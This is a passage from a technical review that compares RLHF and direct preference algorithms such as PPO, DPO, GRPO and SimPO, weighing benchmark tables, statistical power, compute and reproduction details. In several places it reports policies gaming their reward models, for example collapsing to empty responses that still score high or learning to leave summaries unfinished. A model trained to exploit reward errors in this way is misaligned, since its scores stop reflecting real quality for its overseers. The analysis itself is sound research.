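| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

A team that compared DPO only with basic PPO would have concluded that DPO was far better. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the size of updates steady. Larger batches help when success is rare. If 1% of programs pass, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 raises the average number of successes per batch from less than one to about five. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't keep pulling the policy back to a weak starting point.

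With a learned reward, these changes made little difference. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, basic PPO scored 0.706 under a separate reward model and the full version scored 0.718, while offline DPO scored 0.611. The KL coefficient had a larger effect. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's score to 0.629 but DPO's only to 0.597, so a comparison run only at 0.2 would have shown the two methods to be nearly equal.

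On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO more often, 45 to 29.

Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that PPO can surpass the other methods in all cases, but their results include exceptions. At 7 billion parameters, the supervised model solved slightly more APPS problems than PPO at every difficulty level. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, offline DPO solved none because it produced meaningless code. This result is therefore poor evidence of what a working DPO run would achieve.

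Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found nearly the opposite ranking on dialogue. They argued that fine-tuning starts from such a strong model that PPO's critic and clipping are unnecessary. All the online methods used a learned reward, and GPT-4 compared the results with the datasets' own summaries or preferred replies:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
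|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

With the Llama model, PPO's dialogue replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. Replies that short suggest a badly tuned run, so DPO's 30-point lead over PPO probably exaggerates the difference between the algorithms. RLOO represents online training more fairly here. With four responses, it beat DPO in all three settings, although its 2.2-point lead with Llama is about the size of the standard error for 1,000 test prompts.

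### Preference data and reward models

Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot runs. They tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and for PPO four KL coefficients, several batch sizes and up to three epochs. They then compared the two on five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for DPO as for PPO's reward model:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
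| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant across the datasets, but small compared with other sources of variation. The same PPO setup scores 62.2 in the main results and 61.7 in an appendix, so repeated runs may differ by about half a point. According to the text, DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but in the table beside it PPO is ahead by 0.8 to 1.7 points with the ordinary prompts.

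The winner also depends on the task. PPO beat DPO by an average of 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed it by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead on safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Among the four datasets cut to the same size, DPO's average score ranged from 56.7 to 61.0, a spread six times PPO's average lead. Two smaller experiments tested the effects of preference labels and responses separately. Choosing UltraFeedback's pairs by averaging separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, rather than by one overall score, raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0. Using responses from stronger models didn't help. With 10,000 prompts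 each, DPO scored 57.3 on responses from the strongest group of models, 58.1 on the middle group and 57.5 on the weakest.

A better reward model didn't reliably produce a better policy either. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average to 62.8, mostly through better mathematics scores.

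### Where the responses come from

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their responses, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same IPO loss for an online and an offline policy, each with 770 million parameters. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judges and used it to relabel the response pairs in four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then ranked new responses during training.

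At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally won more comparisons, and its best score was higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The online method did better even though Tang and colleagues used only one setting for it and tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline method.

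They then tested whether online training won because it saw a wider range of responses. If so, a new policy trained offline on the same responses should do equally well. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This barely helped on most datasets, though it nearly closed the gap with online training on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, which agrees with Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that Online DPO tolerates stale responses.

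Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. The offline policy improved only slightly over its starting point when trained on pairs written by the final online policy, which was much stronger than any offline policy. Pairs that included at least one response from the starting model worked better. Like Kutalev and Markoff's results, this favours collecting comparisons on the model's own output, even if another model writes better answers.

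Tang and colleagues also found that the offline policy ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60–70% of the time and the online policy less than half the time, yet the online policy wrote better responses. An offline loss of this kind depends only on how the probability of one response changes relative to the other, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the polite reply to the professor's email falls from a probability of 0.4 to 0.2 and the curt one from 0.6 to 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.29, although the polite reply is now half as likely. The remaining 0.7 of probability goes to replies that nobody has compared. An online method would sample those replies and score them.

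The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. The policies were T5 models, which were well behind the best models even in 2024, and the human judge was simulated, so the gap may be a different size in current chatbots.

In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, offline DPO starting from a model fine-tuned on safe answers produced safe responses 71.8% of the time. When the policy wrote new pairs and a reward model labelled them, this rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, level with PPO's 99.6%. But iterative DPO was much less helpful than PPO, scoring $-2.96$ after four rounds against PPO's 4.47. Because the labels changed along with the responses, this tests the effect of new responses less cleanly than Tang and colleagues' experiments do.

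### Comparing losses when both methods are online

To isolate the effect of the loss, a comparison has to train PPO and DPO on fresh responses scored by the same reward model. Results under these conditions are mixed. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO scored 0.678, which closes about three-fifths of the gap between offline DPO's 0.611 and PPO's 0.718. The rest of the gap may come from the loss or from PPO generating new responses more often. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbot runs, however, Online DPO reached a higher win rate than PPO in less than half the time.

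Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that fine-tunes only on the better of two responses. Online training again did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the advantage of sampling new responses during training depends partly on the loss.

Since these comparisons, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have introduced another online method, DPPO (unrelated to DPO), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. It replaces the clipping rule used by PPO and GRPO with one that blocks large absolute changes in probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100 and PPO clips it, even though the absolute change is small. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, but its ratio of 0.81 is within PPO's usual limits.

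Most tests of DPPO used mathematics, but two used a learned reward model, one training Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback and the other a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HH-RLHF. In both, DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final value. The trained Qwen3 model had a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge. A higher training reward can partly reflect errors in the reward model. Neither experiment included DPO, but the results mean that comparing DPO with standard GRPO could understate what online training can achieve.

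### What "equal compute" can mean

None of these studies gave the methods equal GPU time. Each matched something else:

| Study | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Starting model and, for dialogue, preference data | Epochs (5 for PPO and 2 for DPO on dialogue; 16 and 1 on code), computation, tuning |
| Ivison and colleagues | Starting model, labelled pairs, prompts | Epochs (1 for PPO, 3 for DPO), training time |
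| Ahmadian and colleagues | Starting model, prompts, reward model for online methods | Responses per prompt, computation |
| Tang and colleagues | Loss, starting model, labelled pairs, KL divergence | Computation, tuning, updates (4,000 online, up to 20,000 offline) |
| Qi and colleagues | Starting model, dataset, reward model | No DPO run to compare |

Giving each method the same number of prompts favours those that generate several responses per prompt. By the earlier operation counts, RLOO with four responses takes $48NL$ operations per prompt, and DPO takes $16NL$ per pair. Ahmadian and colleagues' narrow result with Llama could therefore change if DPO received three times as many pairs to match RLOO's compute. Giving online and offline runs the same number of updates would probably have widened the gap Tang and colleagues found, because their offline runs could already take five times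 as many updates as the online ones. On Xu and colleagues' programming tasks, limiting PPO to one epoch might shrink its lead over DPO, but giving DPO more epochs wouldn't help, because DPO's performance had already worsened after one epoch.

One method can use more arithmetic than another and still finish sooner. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, PPO took about $20NL$ operations per prompt, plus $12NL$ per pair to train a reward model of the same size. Three epochs of DPO took $48NL$ per pair. If responses were equally long, DPO did 1.5 times as much arithmetic as PPO, yet it finished in about a ninth of the time because generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. They used TPU pods of two sizes and don't say which one ran DPO, so the difference in total TPU time could be twice as large.

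One side experiment compares PPO and DPO at similar training times. Generating responses to 512 prompts at once instead of 64 cut PPO training from 60 hours to 12, but lowered its average score to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 in 9 hours, so the two methods were about level, though PPO needed another 10 hours for its reward model. If an inference engine made generation ten times as fast, the original 60-hour PPO run would take about 9 hours and should still score higher than DPO.

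A fixed tuning budget would favour DPO. Ivison and colleagues could have run DPO nine times in the time they needed for one full PPO run and its reward model. If the true scores of different DPO settings had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of nine would be about 0.7 points above their average, as large as PPO's average lead. A team would need a reliable validation set to identify that best setting, and Ivison and colleagues' two PPO scores for the same setup also differed by about half a point.

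## Large sweeps over many algorithms

The studies in the previous section each compared only a few methods. A larger sweep can run many algorithms on the same models and data, with the same number of tuning attempts for each. But on a fixed budget, each algorithm gets fewer repeated runs and a smaller evaluation, so the differences between algorithms can easily be smaller than the noise.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

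*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 TPU-hours, or about 8.6 TPU-hours per run. Every run started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on the task. Two of the three set-ups used Reddit summaries, one with a learned reward model and the other with a rule that combined a length penalty and overlap with a reference summary. The third used HH-RLHF dialogue with a learned reward.

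For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three hyperparameters, which makes 27 combinations. Every algorithm's sweep included the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty. The third hyperparameter varied by algorithm. For example, it was the group size for GRPO and the sampling temperature for PPO. They picked the best runs by reward and text overlap, then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to compare each algorithm's responses with the starting model's on 200 prompts. The table gives some of the win rates for models trained with a learned reward.

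| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| Rejection sampling optimisation | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

Spangher and colleagues report that the consistent top performers were IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several responses. Their summarisation results support this better than their dialogue results, where IPO barely beat the starting model. Their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, so its score doesn't show how well offline DPO would do.

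With 200 prompts, a measured win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/200}$, or 3.5 points, and a 95% margin of about 7 points. The margin for the difference between two algorithms is about 10 points, or somewhat less because both answered the same prompts. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries could therefore be due to chance, but its 17-point lead over PPO probably isn't.

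The judge adds a second problem. Spangher and colleagues estimate that it picks the better response 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random and the true win rate is $w$, the measured rate is

$$0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w.$$

A model that truly wins 60% of comparisons would appear to win 54%, and detecting that advantage with 80% probability would take about 1,200 prompts. The 200 prompts came from a calculation targeting 80% power, but a sample of that size reaches it only for a measured win rate of about 60%, which corresponds to a true rate of 75%.

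Under the same formula, no model could have an expected score above 70%, yet GRPO scored 75%. The excess may be luck, or the judge may be more accurate when one response is clearly better. The judge and the reward model also both come from the Gemma family, so they may share biases that GRPO learned to exploit, which would inflate the scores.

PPO's modest score is weak evidence against the algorithm. The grid search varied PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature, but not advantage normalisation or batch size, two of the changes that took PPO from worst to best in Xu and colleagues' programming tests. Most algorithms also did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so the best rate for some of them may be lower.

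Other teams would find the sweep hard to repeat. Spangher and colleagues withhold their hardware details "for privacy reasons", which makes the TPU-hours hard to convert into a cost. The number of algorithms is seventeen in the abstract and sixteen in both the introduction and an earlier workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, while the table of win rates has eighteen rows. Even with eighteen algorithms, 27 combinations in three set-ups make 1,458 runs, less than half the stated total. Several of the best settings use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which isn't one of the three values in the grid.

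The listed DPO settings give zero as the best value of $\beta$ for summaries, but with $\beta=0$ the standard DPO loss is the same for every policy and can't train anything. The listed $\beta$ must therefore mean something else, perhaps an extra penalty, and anyone who copied it into another library that uses the standard loss would get no learning.

### How much online DPO varies between runs

A margin of error based on 200 prompts covers only the choice of prompts. It leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be much larger. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for online DPO by repeating most settings with three seeds. The paper compared actively choosing which pairs of responses to label with picking them at random. Its active method selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference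 in implicit reward.

The answer depended heavily on which reward model labelled the pairs. The table gives results for harmlessness training with random selection. The win rate is against the starting model, scored by the same reward model that labelled the pairs. The last column is the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Policy | Reward model | Win rate | Change in accuracy |
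|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Skywork, 8B | 73.6 ± 2.9% | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Beaver, 7B | 54.9 ± 19.9% | −9.6 ± 15.9 |
| Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | 78.9 ± 32.3% | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork, 8B | 77.1 ± 2.8% | +0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 73.7 ± 38.7% | −11.5 ± 16.0 |

The last row would fit two runs with win rates of about 96% and one of about 29%. A team that ran only one seed could have reported either figure. Results were much steadier with Skywork, the strongest of these reward models, but win rates still varied by about 3 points between seeds. If Spangher and colleagues' Gemma models varied as much, two algorithms would need to differ by about 12 points, rather than 10, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

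A model can also have a high win rate when its responses are useless. In one Gemma run with the Beaver reward model, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The policy's win rate under the reward model was still above 70%. Spangher and colleagues saw similar failures, including a model that responded to a request for a summary by repeating one fragment of a word. Reading a few dozen responses would catch either failure with very little effort.

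Active selection mostly prevented these collapses in Gemma, but it didn't reliably raise win rates. With GPT-5-mini as judge, Qwen3 1.7B had a win rate of 85.1% with random selection and 66.4% with active selection, and results varied by only about 1 point across seeds. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Random selection is the better default for a team with a good reward model.

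### Rankings at different model sizes

A sweep at one model size can't show whether its ranking of algorithms holds at another. Xiaoyi Li tested this with OXRL, a framework that implements 51 algorithms on shared code. In about 240 runs, Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, almost entirely on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li took the preference pairs from the models' own answers to those problems and scored the test results by checking whether the answers were correct. The results therefore concern mathematical correctness and may not carry over to human preferences.

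Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, while flexible scoring also accepts correct answers in other formats. Supervised fine-tuning is included for comparison.

| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
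| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – | – |

The headline finding, that the ranking reverses at 7 billion parameters and SimPO goes from worst to best, holds only under strict scoring. Under flexible scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth of the five methods. Li reports that SimPO's unusually well-formatted answers contributed to the reversal, but still recommends SimPO at this size. Even under strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points, and with 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point. A seeding bug also made the repeated 7B runs copies of a single run.

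The 3B results mostly measure formatting. The starting model got 62.9% of the answers right under flexible scoring but 10.7% under strict scoring. Fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.4% but lowered the flexible score by almost 19 points, so a team that looked only at strict scores would have kept a model that answered fewer questions correctly. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score by 20 and 22 points. The flexible scores come from earlier runs than some of the strict ones, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

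Li estimates the effect of model size at about 50 points, far above that of any algorithm, but differences in scoring and prompting weaken this conclusion. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO gained 69 points under strict scoring but 42 under flexible scoring, which means that formatting accounts for much of the apparent effect. The prompts also differed by model size, with no worked examples for the 0.5B models and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

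The experiments don't establish Li's other conclusion, that LoRA didn't cause the reversal. All the 7B runs used LoRA and the main runs at smaller sizes didn't, so size and training method changed together. Li compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at 3B, but format failures dominated the scores, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. There was no fully fine-tuned 7B run. The 7B adapters also trained at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the same as the full models, whereas Oh and colleagues used a rate ten times higher with LoRA on a Qwen model of the same size. Fine-tuning gained only 0.6 points at 7B, possibly because the adapter barely changed the model.

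### What the online runs cost

GRPO had the best score at 1.5 billion parameters, at 58.0% over three seeds, but Li ran no online method at a larger size. At 0.5 billion, GRPO did slightly worse than DPO. The evidence for its advantage therefore comes from one model size and from problems very similar to those it trained on.

On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, the same 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. The spread is 0.54 points and each score has a standard error of about 0.6, so the order is what you'd expect from chance. Li describes it as another reversal, with GRPO falling from first to fourth and SimPO rising from last to second.

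| Model size | Method | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Points gained over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Fine-tuning or DPO | 1 | 4 min | 0.07 | 14.4 |
| 0.5B | GRPO | 2 | 183 min | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| 1.5B | Fine-tuning | 1 | 14 min | 0.23 | 23.2 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 1 | 20 min | 0.33 | 17.9 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 2 | 84 min | 2.8 | 26.8 |

GRPO took 46 times as long as DPO at 0.5 billion parameters but about four times as long at 1.5 billion. Because GRPO used two GPUs and DPO used one, its GPU time was about 90 times as high at the smaller size and 8 times as high at the larger. The larger model finished GRPO in less than half the time the smaller one took, which shouldn't happen if the work is otherwise the same, so the ratio of 46 probably reflects something about those particular runs. The ratio at 1.5 billion is more useful for planning, but longer responses or a learned reward model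 would change it.

The study used roughly 235 GPU-hours. Nine online runs on the smallest model took 54 GPU-hours, nearly as much as ten offline runs at 7 billion parameters (58) and more than the hundred runs that compared DPO variants (30). Evaluation took another 60.

### Twenty versions of DPO

In the best-known part of the study, Li trained 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, on the 1.5B model with five seeds each, for a total of 100 runs. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven of the 19 alternatives scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but none of those gains was statistically significant. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that changing the loss is worth about 1 point.

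The test was too weak to support that. When a study makes 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about one false positive. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by 19 and leaves 0.26%. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. For a variant that is equally noisy, the standard error of the difference is

$$2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.44 \text{ points}.$$

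With so few seeds, a difference must exceed about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to pass the corrected threshold. A variant would need to be truly better by almost 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Li states that the design had 80% power to detect a 1-point difference, but by this calculation the power was less than 1%. Reaching 80% would take around 150 seeds per variant, or about 900 GPU-hours in total at the study's average of 0.3 GPU-hours per run.

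So the result doesn't rule out an advantage of several points for ORPO over DPO. Without the correction, the 95% interval for that advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points, though it is biased in ORPO's favour because ORPO was the best of 19. The claim that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point also conflicts with SimPO's large deficit and with the online runs, where a version of GRPO that uses one ratio for the whole response scored 18 points lower than the usual version.

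ORPO's loss includes ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which may explain its position. Fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% in a separate set of runs. On problems with a single right answer, most of ORPO's benefit may come from imitating correct solutions, and little from the preference term.

SimPO's poor result probably has more to do with its settings. Li used default hyperparameters throughout, reasoning that most practitioners do the same. For SimPO these were $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of $\gamma=0.5$. SimPO's loss depends on $\beta\Delta-\gamma$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses. To reach the margin, $\Delta$ must be 5, so the preferred response's tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average as the rejected one's. With $\beta=1$ and the same margin, a factor of 1.6 is enough. SimPO's inventors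 recommend a ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ of 0.5, but Li's settings gave a ratio of 5.

### Eight losses after careful tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested fewer methods than Li but tuned them far more. They compared eight offline losses and, in most cases, tried at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates for each. The experiments took 651 GPU-days on A100s, about 66 times as many GPU-hours as Li used.

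ORPO and a related one-stage loss, ASFT, normally have no $\beta$. To make the methods comparable, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate first stage and added a $\beta$ to each loss. With Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Tuning $\beta$ added 43 points to ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries, much more than the gaps that most published rankings of losses depend on.

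The table gives each method's best result in two of the set-ups. The summarisation models were trained on human preferences, and the instruction-following models were trained on GPT-4 labels from UltraFeedback. Language models judged the outputs in both tests.

| Loss | How it uses a pair | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Compares the two | 91.2% | 19.0% |
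| IPO | Compares the two | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Compares the two | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Compares the two | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Scores each separately | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Scores each separately | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Scores each separately | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Scores each separately | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of one another, too close to separate with 500 test examples. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, all four pairwise losses, which compare the two responses, beat all four pointwise losses, which score them separately. If the type of loss made no difference, this would happen by chance 1 time in 70, or 1.4%. Mistral 7B showed the same split. ORPO and ASFT are the closest comparison because both score a response by its odds, $p/(1-p)$, and differ mainly in whether they compare the two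 scores. ORPO, which compares them, was 7.4 points ahead.

A small example shows how the two kinds of loss differ. Suppose the polite reply to the professor's email has a score of 3 and the curt one a score of 1, while for another prompt the scores are 1 and $-1$. The better reply leads by 2 in both cases, so a pairwise loss such as DPO's is 0.13 for each. ASFT's loss falls as the better score rises above zero and the worse one drops below it, so it is 1.36 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second. In the first pair, ASFT pushes the curt reply's score down hard because it is above zero, and pushes the polite reply's score up slightly, even though the two are already in the right order.

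Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the model could otherwise use on pairs it still ranks wrongly. The gap would then appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones for either kind of loss to do well. Their toy experiments support this, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and they only assume that the 3B instruction models, where the two groups scored about the same, are the hard case. They also report each method's best score across the sweep, which favours methods with noisier scores, though the gap remained when they averaged each method's three best settings.

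Differences within the pairwise group are small. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on ArenaHard, but each score has a margin of almost 2 points either way. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO didn't consistently beat DPO in preliminary tests on writing product reviews in a particular user's style, and that some did noticeably worse. Those tests measured word overlap with real reviews, which is a poor guide to what people prefer.

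Fine-tuning on less data can also save computation. In the sweep, 5–10% of the UltraChat dataset, or about 10,000 to 21,000 of its 208,000 conversations, was enough for each method to reach at least 95% of the score it achieved after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

### Is SimPO a good default?

In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO for most practitioners with moderate compute and reasonable preference data. They argue that dividing by length discourages padding, that the margin adds regularisation DPO lacks, and that a method without a reference model can't suffer from a poor one. In their table for Llama 3 8B, SimPO scores 34.1% on ArenaHard, compared with 31.2% for PPO and 27.8% for DPO. But they compiled these figures from earlier work and ran no experiments of their own.

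When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on the same data, SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 6 points to 2.5. In Li's runs, which used one fixed setting for each method, SimPO was far behind DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and ahead at 7 billion only under strict scoring. The studies are more consistent than they first appear, since SimPO did at least as well as DPO when well tuned and much worse with poor settings.

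DPO is also sensitive to $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best values for it ranged from 0.003 to 0.05, all below the 0.1 that Li used. But SimPO has a second setting, the margin, that has to suit its $\beta$. SimPO's memory saving over DPO also disappears if a team stores DPO's reference probabilities in advance. A team that can run a sweep on its own data has good reason to include SimPO, with $\beta$ between about 0.5 and 2 and a margin of half that. For a team that will train once with default settings, these results favour DPO.

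## Attempts to reproduce published results

Researchers can check a published result in several ways, and a disagreement means something different in each. Rerunning the released code on the same data tests whether it produces the reported numbers. Reimplementing a method from its description tests whether the description is complete. Applying the method to new models or data tests how general the claim is, and a different result there doesn't show that the original was wrong. Re-evaluating the released model takes less compute because it skips training. The checks below are mostly reimplementations and re-evaluations, and none simply reruns the original training code.

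### OpenAI's summarisation work

In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. It released the preference data, a 1.3-billion-parameter model and some code, but left parts of the training procedure unstated. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and had to guess the missing details. For example, OpenAI trained its PPO models on a million episodes, but the dataset has only 116,722 posts, so Huang and colleagues assumed that OpenAI had reshuffled the posts and gone through them about 8.6 times. For other parts of PPO, they relied on the code of an earlier OpenAI project.

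Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each. They used the same learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each. They also replaced OpenAI's human judges with GPT-3.5.

The reproduction matched the main published pattern, with larger models doing better at every stage. Reward-model accuracy on held-out human choices rose with model size from 62.8% to 66.9% and then 68.9%. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The two larger models also beat OpenAI's released model. PPO's summaries were longer than those of the fine-tuned models, which could have biased the comparison in their favour, but PPO still won when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length.

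The smallest models were less reliable. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs drifted far from their starting point, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned more total reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started running words together without spaces. A weak reward model is a likely cause. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones. The untuned learning rate may also have contributed. Because the base models differ, these failures don't contradict OpenAI's result for its own 1.3-billion-parameter model.

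Huang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same pairs in the same order. DPO's implicit rewards ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the explicit reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They used the reward model's learning rate for DPO and a single value of $\beta$, so a tuned DPO run might narrow the gap.

### Small details that change what the model learns

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, one of which concerns padding. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens and leaves those tokens out of the loss. Many programs use the end-of-text token for padding, so the loss also leaves out the real end-of-text token and the model doesn't learn to stop. Using a separate padding token avoids this.

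When the reward model scores a summary, only its output at the end-of-text token is valid, because training uses only that output. Its outputs at earlier tokens are almost always negative. In one example, the output was $-4.87$ at the first token and $0.65$ at the end. A summary that reaches the 53-token limit without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a score of $-1$, and they suspect OpenAI did the same.

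The reward model's zero point matters because unfinished summaries get a fixed score of $-1$. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set a zero point, so one reward model might give good summaries an average of $+5$ and another $-5$. Leaving a good summary unfinished would lose six points with the first model but gain four with the second, and PPO would then train the policy not to finish. OpenAI shifted the scores so that human-written summaries average zero, and Huang and colleagues did the same. Even then, $-1$ is a mild penalty. One finished summary from a supervised model scored $-3.4$, so it would have scored higher unfinished.

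PPO's critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so it also gives low outputs at early tokens. In the example above, it would predict $-4.87$ at the first token of a summary that finally scores $0.65$, an error of about 5.5 points before counting any KL penalty. Huang and colleagues still recommend this starting point, citing earlier evidence that it improves the first policy updates.

They also turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, two passes through the same weights give different probabilities. If a token had probability 0.50 during generation and 0.45 on the next pass, PPO's importance ratio would be 0.9 before the policy had changed, and the measured KL divergence would also be wrong.

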